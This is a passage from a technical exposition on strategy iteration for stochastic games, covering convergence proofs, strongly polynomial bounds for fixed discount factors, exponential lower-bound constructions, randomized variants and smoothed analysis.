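The algorithm improves the strategy of one player, here Max. It starts from any pure stationary strategy and repeats four steps:

1. Find Min's best reply to Max's current strategy.
2. Solve the n linear equations for the payoffs of this pair.
3. At each of Max's states, compute the worth of every action from these payoffs. Switch to the best action if it is worth more than the current one, and otherwise keep the current one.
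4. Stop if no action has changed.

Step 1 requires solving a Markov decision process for Min, which can be done by linear programming. It can also be done by strategy iteration with the roles reversed. Max has only one action per state in that inner run, so there is no best response for Max to compute.

In the two-state game at γ = 1/2, suppose Max starts with "stay", which makes A worth 2. At B, always paying gives Max 6 + 1 = 7 and always delaying gives 8, so Min's best reply is "pay" and the payoffs at (A, B) are (2, 7). Under these payoffs "stay" is worth 2 and "gamble" is worth 2/4 + 7/4 = 2.25, so Max switches to "gamble". Min's best reply is again "pay", and the payoffs rise to (2.4, 7.2). "Stay" is now worth 2.2, less than the 2.4 from "gamble", so Max keeps gambling and the algorithm stops at the values found earlier.

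Strategy iteration can also improve Min's strategy, and the payoffs then decrease to the same values. If Min starts with "delay", Max's best reply is "gamble", which gives payoffs (8/3, 8). At B, "pay" is worth 22/3, which is less than 8, so Min switches to it and the payoffs fall to (2.4, 7.2).

Ronald Howard introduced the one-player version of strategy iteration in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), and it is still often called policy iteration or Howard's algorithm. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp described a two-player version for long-run averages in 1966. Hansen and colleagues trace the version for discounted games to Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair, who published it in 1973 for games with simultaneous moves, where it only approaches the solution and may never finish.

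### Why it stops at an optimum

Let w be the list of payoffs that Max's current strategy secures against Min's best reply. At each of Min's states, w(s) is the smallest worth of any action, because Min is already playing a best reply. At each of Max's states, w(s) is the worth of the current action, which is at most the largest worth of any action there. Applying the Shapley operator T therefore gives Tw ≥ w at every state.

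Now let w′ be the payoffs of Max's next strategy, again against Min's best reply. Let U be the Shapley operator of the game in which Max has only the actions of this next strategy. These are the actions that T picks when it acts on w, so Uw = Tw ≥ w. Since U never turns a larger list into a smaller one, applying it again and again gives

w ≤ Uw ≤ U²w ≤ …,

and this sequence converges to the only fixed point of U, which is w′. Hence

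w ≤ Tw ≤ w′.

No payoff falls from one iteration to the next. If Max switches at some state, the new action is worth more than the old one, so Tw and w′ are both above w there. The algorithm therefore never returns to a strategy it has left, and it has to stop because Max has finitely many pure stationary strategies. When it stops, no action is worth more than the current one at any of Max's states, so Tw = w. The payoffs then solve the optimality equations and are the values of the game.

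Strategy iteration keeps the current action in a tie because it might otherwise never stop. In the two-state game at γ = 0.4, "stay" and "gamble" are equally good, so a program without this rule could alternate between them forever while the payoffs stayed at 5/3 and 20/3.

The payoffs still rise if, in step 3, Max switches at only one state, or to an action that is better than the current one but not the best. Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki (2021), in *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games*, use this freedom to prove many variants correct at once, including on games that may never stop. They also show that when the only chance moves are fair coin tosses, every variant takes at most 2ʳ times a polynomial number of rounds, where r is the number of coin-toss states.

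The proof works only if Min replies optimally before Max switches. If both players switch at once, w may be too high at some of Min's states, and then Tw ≥ w fails. Chatterjee and colleagues cite work by Condon showing that this simultaneous version may not converge on simple stochastic games.

A user can also stop the algorithm early, and the current strategy still guarantees Max the payoffs w. Value iteration, by contrast, can cause a further loss when it turns approximate values into a strategy.

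### A round gains at least as much as a round of value iteration

Starting from w, one round of value iteration gives Tw, while one round of strategy iteration gives w′, which lies between Tw and the true values v. Each round of strategy iteration therefore multiplies the error, meaning the largest difference from v at any state, by at most γ. In the two-state game, one round of value iteration takes (2, 7) to (2.25, 7), and one round of strategy iteration takes it to (2.4, 7.2).

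A round of strategy iteration takes much more computation because it includes finding a best reply, but the algorithm doesn't have to run until the error is tiny. Meister and Holzbaur used the comparison for one player decades before the results below. They counted rounds until the error was too small for any wrong action to remain, so their bound on the number of rounds still grew with the number of digits in the input.

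A bound that doesn't depend on the number of digits in the input has to count actions instead. Max can return to an action after dropping it, so counting how often Max drops an action doesn't immediately give a bound. In the following game, Min has no choices, γ is 1/2, and "end" is a state that pays 0 forever.

- At X, "safe" pays 1 and leads to the end, and "go" pays 0 and leads to Y.
- At Y, "stop" pays 0 and leads to the end, and "on" pays 0 and leads to Z.
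- At Z, "small" pays 0 and "big" pays 8, and both lead to the end.

| Round | Strategy at X, Y, Z | Payoffs from X, Y, Z | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go, stop, small | 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| 1 | safe, stop, big | 1, 0, 8 | 4 |
| 2 | safe, on, big | 1, 4, 8 | 1 |
| 3 | go, on, big | 2, 4, 8 | 0 |

Max drops "go" in round 1, because Y looks worthless at that point, and returns to it in round 3, after the 8 at Z has propagated back to Y. But Max never returns to "small" after dropping it. The proof that strategy iteration is fast shows that every non-optimal strategy contains an action that must soon disappear for good.

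### Ye's argument for one player

Yinyu Ye found the first strongly polynomial algorithm for Markov decision processes with a fixed discount factor, in *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (2002). It is an interior-point method, which solves a linear program by moving through the inside of the region the constraints allow. In *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011), Ye proved the same for two much older and simpler methods, Howard's algorithm and the simplex method with George Dantzig's original rule. For these problems, the simplex method with Dantzig's rule amounts to strategy iteration with a single switch per round, always the one with the largest immediate gain.

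The shortfall of an action is the value of its state minus the worth of the action, computed from the true values v. Optimal actions have shortfall 0. In the three-state example, "safe" has shortfall 1, "stop" has 4 and "small" has 8.

Ye's proof uses the duality theory of linear programming, and the quantities in it have a concrete meaning. Start one play from each state, and count how often the player uses each action, with a use at step k counting as γᵏ. For any strategy, two things hold:

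- The counts add up to n/(1−γ), and every action in the strategy has a count of at least 1, because one of the plays starts at its state.
- The errors at all the states add up to the sum of count times shortfall over the actions in the strategy.

In round 0 of the example, "stop" has a count of 1.5, and "go" and "small" have 1 each. The sum is 1.5 × 4 + 1 × 8 = 14, which matches the total error 2 + 4 + 8.

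If the total error is E, some action in the strategy therefore has a shortfall of at least E(1−γ)/n. Any later strategy that uses this action has a total error at least as large as the action's shortfall, so once the total error drops below E(1−γ)/n, strategy iteration never uses the action again.

If the largest immediate gain from any switch is Δ, the same counting shows that the total error is at most nΔ/(1−γ) and that making this switch reduces it by at least Δ. Each such switch therefore removes at least a fraction (1−γ)/n of the total error. About (n/(1−γ)) · log(n/(1−γ)) switches are enough to rule out one action permanently, and there are at most m actions, so the total is at most about (mn/(1−γ)) · log(n/(1−γ)) switches. A round of Howard's algorithm gains at least as much as the best single switch, so the same bound applies to its number of rounds.

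### The proof for two players

Two-player games have no known linear program of reasonable size, so Ye's proof, which uses duality, seemed limited to one-player problems. Hansen and colleagues replaced the quantities from duality with ones that make sense in a game. They also replaced the estimate of progress per switch with the comparison to value iteration, which removed a factor of n from Ye's bound for Howard's algorithm. Their theorem gives the first strongly polynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic games with a fixed discount factor.

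*Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games* (Akian and Gaubert, 2013) shortens the proof by tracking the largest error at any state instead of the total. Suppose Max's current strategy is not optimal. Let a be the action in that strategy with the largest shortfall, L. The proof follows from three facts about a and L.

Every action in the current strategy is within L of the best, so the current error is at most L/(1−γ) by the earlier bound for nearly optimal play. After j more rounds, the error is at most γʲL/(1−γ), by the comparison with value iteration.

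Any strategy of Max that uses a has an error of at least L. Let w′ be the payoffs of such a strategy and s the state where a is available. Then w′(s) is the worth of a under w′. Since w′ is at most v in every state, w′(s) is at most the worth of a under v, which is v(s) − L.

If the strategy j rounds later still uses a, both bounds apply to it, so

L ≤ γʲL/(1−γ).

L cancels, which leaves γʲ ≥ 1−γ, and this fails as soon as j is greater than log(1−γ)/log γ. So after

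p = 1 + ⌊log(1−γ)/log γ⌋

rounds, the action a has gone for good (the half-brackets mean rounding down).

Because of this cancellation, the digits of the input don't matter. If two actions differ in worth by just 10⁻¹⁰⁰, value iteration has to reduce its error below that difference to determine which is better. In the argument above, the error only has to fall relative to L, by a factor that depends on γ alone, so the same argument works whether L is 8 or 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

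Every p rounds, then, at least one more of Max's actions disappears. It can't be one that has disappeared before, since the current strategy uses it. Let m₁ be the number of Max's actions and n₁ the number of Max's states. Once m₁ − n₁ actions have gone, only one is left at each state, and that strategy must be optimal. Strategy iteration therefore reaches an optimal strategy after at most

(m₁ − n₁) · p

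rounds. Since log(1/γ) is at least 1−γ, p is at most 1 + (1/(1−γ)) · log(1/(1−γ)).

In the two-state game, p is 2 and Max has one spare action, so the bound is 2 rounds, and the run above took 1 round. In the three-state example, the bound is 6 and the run took 3. The following table shows the bound for a game with 100 states, 50 per player, and two actions in each state.

| γ | Rounds until one action disappears (p) | Bound on all rounds |
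|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 22,950 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 345,250 |

Max has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) pure stationary strategies in this game. The bound depends only on the number of Max's spare actions, so if Min has fewer, it is better to improve Min's strategy and let Max reply.

The original theorem of Hansen and colleagues allows more rounds, up to

(m+1) · (1 + log(n²/(1−γ)) / log(1/γ)),

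which is on the order of (m/(1−γ)) · log(n/(1−γ)). For the game in the table with γ = 0.9, this is about 22,000 instead of 1,100. Their proof follows Ye in adding up the errors over all states. One factor of n comes from the counts, which add up to n/(1−γ). The other comes from the comparison with value iteration, which controls only the largest error, and the total can be n times as large.

Akian and Gaubert removed the log n from this bound in 2013, and Bruno Scherrer did the same for the one-player case that year. Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) present its removal as an improvement on the best known rate for discounted games, but Akian and Gaubert's bound is slightly sharper because it counts only one player's actions.

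### From rounds to arithmetic operations

Each round includes a best reply for Min, and this has to be strongly polynomial as well. General algorithms for linear programs don't qualify, because the number of operations they perform grows with the length of the numbers. Strategy iteration on Min's problem does qualify. If Min has m₂ actions at n₂ states, the inner run takes at most (m₂ − n₂) · p rounds. Each inner round solves n linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ operations, and computes the worth of every action, which takes on the order of mn. The whole computation therefore needs at most on the order of

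(m₁ − n₁)(m₂ − n₂) · p² · (n³ + mn)

operations. For the game with 100 states and γ = 0.9, this allows 50 × 50 × 22² = 1.21 million systems of 100 equations. That is roughly 10¹² operations, or under twenty minutes at a billion per second, compared with the forty trillion years for testing every pair of strategies.

The numbers also stay short, as strongly polynomial time requires. Each round passes only a strategy to the next, which recomputes the payoffs from the original input, so rounding errors can't build up and the fractions can't keep growing. By Cramer's rule, the length of these fractions is polynomial in the length of the input.

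### Why γ has to be fixed

The bound depends on γ through p, which grows slightly faster than 1/(1−γ) and is about 13.8 million for γ = 0.999999. For any fixed γ, p² is a constant, but when γ is part of the input, both p² and 1/(1−γ) can be exponential in the input length.

The bound remains strongly polynomial when the discount factor varies between games, as long as 1/(1−γ) grows no faster than some polynomial in n. For example, γ can be 1 − 1/n², in which case play lasts n² steps on average if 1−γ is read as the probability of stopping at each step.

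Strategy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds than this upper bound allows. For γ close to 1, however, Oliver Friedmann constructed games on which it needs exponentially many rounds.

### The same proof without a discount factor

The proof uses discounting only to make the error shrink by a fixed factor per round, and some undiscounted games have this property under a different measure of error. Suppose every play ends with probability 1 whatever the players do, as in Condon's stopping games. Let t(s) be the largest expected number of remaining steps from s under any pair of strategies, and let K be the largest value of t(s) over all states. Any action at s uses up one step, so the expected t of the next state is at most t(s) − 1, which is at most (1 − 1/K) · t(s). If the error at each state s is divided by t(s), the Shapley operator is therefore a contraction with factor 1 − 1/K.

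Akian and Gaubert show that this rescaling doesn't change which strategies the algorithm visits, so the bound on the number of rounds still holds with 1 − 1/K in place of γ. With better weights, they can replace this factor with the largest spectral radius of any strategy pair's transition matrix. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, and here it is the long-run factor by which the chance that play is still going shrinks at each step.

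Chatterjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion for reachability games and give an example of how much it can help. In a chain of n states, play stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves one state forward, ending after the last state. The chance of finishing within n steps, which older analyses of value iteration relied on, is only 1/2ⁿ, while the spectral radius is 1/2 for every n. Akian and Gaubert's theorem already covers this case, because it allows a different discount factor at each state, and a chance of reaching a sink works like a lower discount factor. Chatterjee and colleagues nevertheless present their result as the first strongly polynomial bound for reachability games.

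Games with long-run average payoffs never end, but a similar bound holds if play returns to one particular state within K steps on average, wherever it starts and whatever the players do. The two-state game fails this condition because "stay" can keep play at A forever and "delay" can keep it at B. If Min could only choose "pay", play would return to A within 1.5 steps on average, and Akian and Gaubert's bound for K = 1.5 would be a single round.

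Researchers have also extended the result for fixed γ to robust Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the player prepares for the worst case. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) cites several papers from the same year for this extension.

### Faster exact solutions for one player

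Removing bad actions one after another also works without strategy iteration. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, turn any approximate method for one-player problems into an exact one. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

- Pick a strategy and compute its payoffs exactly.
- Replace the reward of every action with its gain over the strategy, meaning its worth under these payoffs minus the payoff at its state. Then solve the new problem approximately.
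- Discard every action whose estimated shortfall is too large to be an effect of the approximation. If there is none, the strategy is optimal.

In the new problem the chosen strategy has payoff 0 everywhere, and the optimal values equal its errors. Without this shift, the approximate method would have to detect a tiny error among huge rewards, and its running time would depend on their ratio. After the shift (and after removing actions with extremely negative gains), an accuracy of about 1−γ relative to the rewards is enough. If the strategy isn't optimal, its worst action has a shortfall of at least 1−γ times its largest error, so each round discards at least one action.

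The number of rounds can therefore be as large as m. Graur and colleagues reduce it to about n, up to logarithmic factors, by picking the strategy at random. Each round discards every action that is at least as bad as the worst one in the chosen strategy. The worst of n random picks typically lies near the top 1/n of all actions by shortfall, so a round removes about one action in n.

The table below compares operation counts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for a problem with 100 states, 1,000 actions and γ = 0.99. The exponent 2.37 comes from the fastest known matrix multiplication algorithms, which are only of theoretical interest.

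| Method | Operations | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ye's interior-point method | m⁴ | 10¹² |
| Howard's algorithm | (n^2.37·m + n·m²)/(1−γ) | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Graur and colleagues, with value iteration | n^2.37·m + n·m²/(1−γ) | 10¹⁰ |
| Graur and colleagues, randomised, with an interior-point method | n²·m + n^3.5 | 2 × 10⁷ |

The running times of the methods in the first and last rows depend on γ only through a factor of log(1/(1−γ)), so these methods solve one-player games in polynomial time even when γ is part of the input. If they are used to compute Min's best replies in a two-player game, the number of operations for the whole game grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ) instead of 1/(1−γ)². The remaining factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the rounds in which Max improves, so a faster one-player method cannot remove it.

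## What happens to strategy iteration when the discount factor is close to one?

For a fixed discount factor γ, the bound on the number of rounds of strategy iteration grows slightly faster than 1/(1−γ). This leaves open whether the algorithm really slows down as γ approaches 1 or whether the bound is loose. For a long time the bound seemed loose, because nobody knew a game on which Howard's rule, which switches to the best action at every state, needed more than linearly many rounds. Then *A Super-Polynomial Lower Bound for the Parity Game Strategy Improvement Algorithm* (Friedmann, 2009) gave a family of parity games on which the rule needs exponentially many.

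### A game that counts in binary

The construction relies on the fact that the immediate gain from a switch can be far smaller than the true gain. Suppose γ = 0.99 and Max owns a state D with two actions. "Out" gives Max 1 and ends the game, and "in" gives Max 0.3 and leads to Min's state E. At E, Min can give Max 0 and return to D, or give Max 10 and end the game.

While Max plays "out", Min's best reply at E is to return, which means paying 0.99 instead of the 10 for leaving. "In" is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.28, only slightly more than "out". But if Max switches to "in", Min would pay 14.9 from E by always returning, so Min leaves and pays 10. D is then worth 0.3 + 9.9 = 10.2. The algorithm computes a gain of 0.28 from the switch, but the true gain is 9.2. If D had a third action worth 1.5, Howard's rule would choose that one instead of "in".

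The trap occurs only when the discount factor is close to 1. At γ = 0.9, circling forever from D is worth only 0.3/0.19 ≈ 1.58 to Max, so Min never has to leave the cycle.

The full proof, in *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms* (Friedmann, 2011), uses n loops of this kind as the bits of a binary counter. A bit is 1 if Max currently plays "in" and 0 otherwise. A chain of Max's states, called the deceleration lane, supplies the distracting third actions. At first, Max moves from every state in the lane straight to the same exit. Going through the neighbouring state gives a slightly higher payoff, but only after Max has made the same switch at that neighbour. Max's choice therefore changes at one state of the lane per round, and each change creates a new best entry point for the loops outside.

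As long as a loop can reach these new entry points, Max keeps switching to them and never plays "in". Loops for low bits have fewer connections to the lane, as *Symmetric Strategy Improvement* (2015) explains, so they are the first to run out of new entry points. When the lowest 0 turns into a 1, another exit briefly becomes the better one. All the states in the lane switch to it at once, which resets the lane, and the loops for the lower bits open again. The 1s below the new 1 have then become 0s, so the binary number has increased by 1. The algorithm goes through all 2ⁿ settings before it stops.

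The 2011 paper also has an n-bit version with 21n states that takes at least 2ⁿ rounds. With 30 bits, it has 630 states and takes more than a billion rounds.

Friedmann then showed that strategy iteration makes the same switches when the standard reductions turn these parity games into discounted ones. The ten-bit game has 210 states and colours up to 246, and the reduction makes 1/(1−γ) a number with 579 digits. This is consistent with the theorem for fixed γ, whose bound is at least as large as that number, although γ takes fewer than 4,000 bits to write down.

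### Other switching rules, and games with one player

Each such lower bound applies to one switching rule, so researchers had to build a new counter for each rule. Friedmann's 2011 paper also covers a rule by Sven Schewe that finds the best combination of improving switches in each round. Cunningham's rule goes through the actions in a fixed cyclic order and makes one switch at a time. Avis and Friedmann proved an exponential lower bound for it in *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (2013).

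Zadeh's rule chooses the improving action it has used least often. This makes a binary counter harder to build, because a counter's lowest bit changes far more often than its highest. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Zadeh's pivot rule* (2019) represents each bit with several loops, only one of which determines the bit's value at any time. On this construction, the rule takes at least 2ⁿ rounds if ties between actions used equally often are broken in a particular way.

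The slowdown can occur without an opponent. John Fearnley showed in 2010 that Howard's rule can take exponentially many rounds on undiscounted Markov decision processes (recounted in Zwick 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*). Chance, like Min, can make a large gain look small before the switch. Suppose "in" returns to D with probability 0.99 and leads to a prize of 10 with probability 0.01, without discounting. While Max's strategy is to play "out" for 1, trying "in" once is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. After the switch, "in" is worth 10, because Max keeps trying until the prize comes.

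Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers extended the exponential bound to discounted problems in 2012, when the discount factor γ is part of the input. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (Mei, 2026) lists this result along with later results by Zhong and Ye, which need no chance moves, and by Disser and Mosis, which concern Dantzig's rule.

| Rule | Switches in each round | Exponential lower bound for |
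|---|---|---|
| Howard's | best action at every state | two players; one player, with or without chance |
| Schewe's | best combination of improving actions | two players |
| Cunningham's | next improving action in a cyclic order | two players |
| Zadeh's | improving action used least often | two players, with a particular tie-breaking rule |
| Dantzig's | action with the largest immediate gain | one player with chance; two players without chance |

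### A slow rule is not a hard problem

These results show that particular rules are slow on particular games, not that the games are hard to solve. Linear programming solves every one-player problem in polynomial time, including Fearnley's. Friedmann's parity games are also easy, since Min wins from every state and every play under the strategies the algorithm visits ends in the same one-state loop.

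A lower bound for one rule doesn't show that strategy iteration is slow under every rule. Friedmann proves that some rule always needs at most as many rounds as Max has states. This rule fixes an optimal strategy σ* and, in every round, switches to the action of σ* wherever that is an improvement. If the current strategy σ isn't optimal, it also isn't optimal in the smaller game where Max has only the actions of σ and σ*. So σ has an improving switch in that game, which must be to an action of σ*. Each round therefore makes Max's strategy agree with σ* in at least one more state, and Max never switches back.

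This rule is useless in practice because it requires knowing the answer in advance. But it shows that a short sequence of improving switches always exists, and that the difficulty is in choosing which switches to make. Choosing the best switches for one round, as Schewe's rule does, is not enough, because the best strategy after one round may not lead to the best strategy after two.

### Random choices

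It is harder to construct a bad example for a rule that makes random choices than for a fixed rule. In 1992 Gil Kalai and, independently, Jiří Matoušek, Micha Sharir and Emo Welzl found randomized versions of the simplex method whose expected number of steps is subexponential. The exponent grows roughly with the square root of the problem's dimension instead of the dimension itself. Walter Ludwig adapted the idea to simple stochastic games in 1995, and Henrik Björklund and Sergei Vorobyov extended it to games with more than two actions per state.

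Zwick calls their algorithm Random-Action-Removal. It improves the strategy of one player, say Max, and works as follows:

1. Pick a random action that Max's current strategy doesn't use, and remove it from the game.
2. Solve the smaller game by the same method, starting from the current strategy.
3. Put the removed action back. If switching to it doesn't improve the strategy just found, that strategy is optimal.
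4. Otherwise make the switch, and solve the whole game by the same method, starting from the new strategy.

The new starting point in step 4 restricts what can happen next, even though the step seems to start over. The three-state example from the previous section shows how. Max starts with "go", "stop" and "small" at X, Y and Z, so the algorithm removes one of "safe", "on" and "big", each with probability 1/3.

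| Removed action | Best payoffs without it (X, Y, Z) | Strategy after the switch | Choices settled for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 1, 0, 0 | safe, stop, big | Z |
| on | 1, 0, 8 | safe, on, big | Y and Z |
| safe | 2, 4, 8 | no switch needed | all |

Suppose the algorithm removes "on". After the switch, the payoffs are 1, 4 and 8. A strategy needs both "on" and "big" to achieve these payoffs. Since payoffs never fall, Max will use both actions in every later iteration, and only the choice at X is still open. The algorithm works without identifying which choices are settled.

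The unused actions can be ranked by how good the best strategy without each one is, from worst to best. If the removed action has rank i and the switch in step 4 is necessary, Max must use every action of rank 1 to i from then on, and these actions belong to i different states. The rank is random, so on average the second call has only about half as many open states.

If Max has n₁ states with two actions each, the expected number of strategies that the algorithm visits is therefore at most F(n₁), where F(0) = 1 and

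F(n) = F(n−1) + (F(0) + F(1) + … + F(n−1))/n.

The first term covers the smaller game in step 2, where the state that lost an action has no choice left. The second term averages over the n possible ranks. This gives F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3.5 and F(3) ≈ 5.7, and F(n) is always less than e^(2√n). For 100 states, F(100) is about 28 million, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ strategies.

With more than two actions per state, the number of Max's actions, m₁, also enters the exponent.

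| Analysis | Games | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ludwig, 1995 | two actions per state | e^O(√n₁) |
| Björklund and Vorobyov | any number of actions | e^O(√(n₁ ln(m₁/√n₁))) |
| Hansen and Zwick, 2015 | any number of actions, more complicated algorithm | e^O(√(n₁ ln(m₁/n₁))) |
| Zwick, July 2026 | any number of actions, Random-Action-Removal | e^O(√(n₁ ln(m₁/n₁))) |

Björklund and Vorobyov used an analysis for a wider class of problems, which only counts actions. Zwick's analysis also uses the fact that every strategy has exactly one action at each state, so once the action at a state is settled, that state and all its actions can be removed. If there are three actions per state, the logarithm in the last two rows is a constant, and the exponent is proportional to √n₁, as in Ludwig's case. For 100 such states, Zwick's bound is e^(2√200), about 2 × 10¹², while the number of strategies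 is about 5 × 10⁴⁷. With more than three actions per state on average, the bound in the table requires a finer analysis, which Zwick worked out with help from the AI systems Gemini and ChatGPT.

The algorithm needs randomness only once, to put Max's states in a random order at the start (Auger, Coucheney and Strozecki, 2019, *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Nodes Faster Using Bland's Rule*). It then always switches the first state in this order that has an improving action. With two actions per state, the expected number of strategies is still at most e^(2√n₁).

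None of these bounds depends on γ. Before November 2026 they were the best known for general games with γ close to 1, and no deterministic algorithm had a bound close to them.

### Games with few chance states

A game can be easy to solve even when γ is close to 1 if it has few chance states. The proof in *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices* (Gimbert and Horn, 2009) starts from the observation that between two chance states, the players only compete over which chance state comes next. Max wants the one with the highest value and Min the one with the lowest, so the players only need to know how the chance states rank by value.

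With k chance states there are k! possible orders. For each one, the algorithm works out which chance state Max can force from every position, which is a game without chance and takes almost linear time. It then computes the values under the resulting strategies and checks two conditions:

- The values of the chance states must come out in the assumed order.
- Every chance state must have a positive probability of leading directly to a region that ranks higher in this order. Otherwise Max might rely on a loop in which Min could trap the play.

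Gimbert and Horn prove that some order always passes, and that any order that passes gives optimal strategies. The running time is proportional to k! times the size of the game, where k is the number of chance states. A game with three chance states has only six orders to test, even if the players own a million other states.

Dai and Ge reduced the factor k! to about √(k!) by starting from a good random choice, and Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen used value iteration to reduce it to about 2ᵏ for fair coins. For k = 10, these factors are 3,628,800, about 1,900 and 1,024. If the coins aren't fair, the running time of the 2ᵏ method grows exponentially with the number of digits in the probabilities. Auger and colleagues avoid this by improving an order step by step, with random choices like Ludwig's. Their algorithm's expected running time is 2^O(k) times a polynomial in the size of the game and the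 length of its probabilities.

### Games without chance

Dantzig's rule looked promising for games without chance moves because Post and Ye had proved that it takes a strongly polynomial number of steps in the one-player case for every γ. Post and Ye measure progress by the new loops that the player's switches create, but in a two-player game the opponent can respond to a switch by breaking the loop.

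In *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial* (June 2026), Mei, Sun and Ye avoid this difficulty by studying forward games, in which no loop contains actions of both players, though each player may have loops of their own. Chess and Go fit this description if a forbidden repetition counts as the end of the game. They proved that Dantzig's rule needs at most on the order of n⁶m⁴ log⁴n switches on forward games, whatever γ is. The algorithm doesn't need to use the fact that the game is forward. A version that does use it can solve the parts of the game from back to front as one-player problems, which takes on the order of n³m² log²n switches.

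In October, Mei showed that the restriction matters. In Mei's games, Min improves and Max replies. The games have h levels, and at each level Min chooses between two branches, which lead to different states at the next level. On each branch, Max can either let play continue or send it back to Min's state.

A level is wrong if Min's current branch leads to the next state with the higher value, and right otherwise. At a wrong level, the other branch looks hardly better, because Max would respond there by sending the play back. Its apparent gain is roughly a constant that Mei can set separately for each level, and each level's constant is at least twice that of the level above. Dantzig's rule therefore always corrects the lowest wrong level.

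Correcting a level reverses which of the two states at that level is cheaper. The level below was right, so it is now wrong, which reverses the order there too, and so on down to the bottom. With three levels, writing 1 for wrong and 0 for right and putting the highest level first, the run is

111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001, 000.

This is a binary countdown, and with h levels it takes exactly 2ʰ − 1 switches. A game with 20 levels has 82 states and 162 actions and takes 1,048,575 switches. Its discount factor is so close to 1 that 1/(1−γ) is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸.

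The slowdown occurs even when costs are small. Mei also builds games in which every cost is −1, 0 or 1. These games need many more states, on the order of h⁵, but still take 2ʰ − 1 switches. For long-run averages, by contrast, Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial with these costs.

### Speed in practice

The bad examples are carefully constructed and don't resemble ordinary games. Friedmann himself reported in 2009 that strategy iteration usually does very well on random games, practical examples and families of games that people had considered difficult.

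Křetínský and colleagues compared strategy iteration with value iteration and quadratic programming on models from program verification and some handmade ones. The table gives running times in seconds for six of these models, where a dash means no answer within 15 minutes. They used a version of value iteration that guarantees a bound on its error and an improved version of Condon's quadratic program.

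| Model | States | Value iteration | Strategy iteration | Quadratic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verification | 106,524 | 72 | 79 | – |
| verification | 172,240 | 13 | 19 | – |
| verification | 400,000 | 10 | 11 | 98 |
| verification | 480,464 | – | 825 | – |
| handmade | 20,003 | 226 | – | – |
| handmade | 61 | – | – | under 1 |

Strategy iteration and value iteration took about the same time on most models, but only strategy iteration solved the two hardest models with 480,464 states, in 825 and 500 seconds. Its failure on the game with 61 states is weak evidence about its switching rule, because that game was designed to defeat value iteration, which the program used to compute the opponent's replies.

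Smoothed analysis is meant to explain such results. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method is fast. An adversary first chooses the game, with rewards between −1 and 1, and then a small random amount is added to every reward. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if its average running time over this noise is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1 over the size of the noise.

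Noise helps because it makes near-ties unlikely. If all the rewards are fixed except that of one of Max's actions, there is a threshold t above which that action is optimal. Below t, the action falls short of optimal by exactly the distance from its reward to t. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, the probability that the reward is below t by less than δ is at most 40δ. In a game with 200 actions, the probability that at least one suboptimal action falls short by less than a millionth is therefore below 1%.

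In 2011 researchers claimed a polynomial smoothed bound for mean-payoff games, but the claim was wrong and they retracted it. *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* recovered part of it in 2024, for games without chance whose long-run average is the same from every state. That result holds only with high probability, which is weaker than a bound on the expected time, because an algorithm could take so long in the remaining cases that its average time is no longer polynomial. Restarting the algorithm doesn't help, since the noise is part of the input.

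In October 2026, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* removed both restrictions for games without chance. Its algorithm restarts strategy iteration with discount factors 1 − 1/e, 1 − 1/e², 1 − 1/e³ and so on. Early runs are short because 1/(1−γ) is small, and the noise makes it likely that one of them finds optimal strategies for the original game. Loff and Skomra independently obtained results for both strategy iteration and value iteration on general games without chance.

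The argument can't extend to games with chance, because Christ and Yannakakis proved in 2023 that strategy iteration has superpolynomial smoothed complexity even on Markov decision processes, which have only one player. Strategy iteration solves many verification models with chance moves in seconds, and smoothed analysis doesn't explain this speed.

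## How can these games be solved in polynomial time for every discount factor?

Value iteration can need about 1/(1−γ) rounds, and strategy iteration with a fixed switching rule can need exponentially many when γ is close to 1. Since γ takes only about log(1/(1−γ)) digits to write down, the running time of a polynomial algorithm can grow no faster than some power of this logarithm. The algorithm of November 2026 meets this limit. It uses only the fact behind Shapley's theorem, that the values are the only fixed point of a map that brings any two guesses closer together, and it searches for that point directly instead of iterating towards it.

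### Parity games and quasipolynomial time

In 2017 Cristian Calude and colleagues found an algorithm for parity games that runs in quasipolynomial time, meaning at most 2 to the power (log L)ᶜ steps for some constant c, where L is the input length in bits. For c = 2 the bound is L^(log L), which is about 10³⁰ steps for a 1,000-bit input. This is far more than a typical polynomial but far less than 2^L, which is about 10³⁰¹.

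The algorithm keeps a short record of a play instead of its whole history. In a game with n states, the record has about log n slots. If slot i is filled, the play contains 2ⁱ moments such that the largest colour between each of them and the next is even. Once such a chain has more than n moments, two of them must be at the same state, so the play has closed a loop whose largest colour is even, which is what Max wants. Each slot holds a single colour, so a game with c colours has only about n^(log c) possible records.

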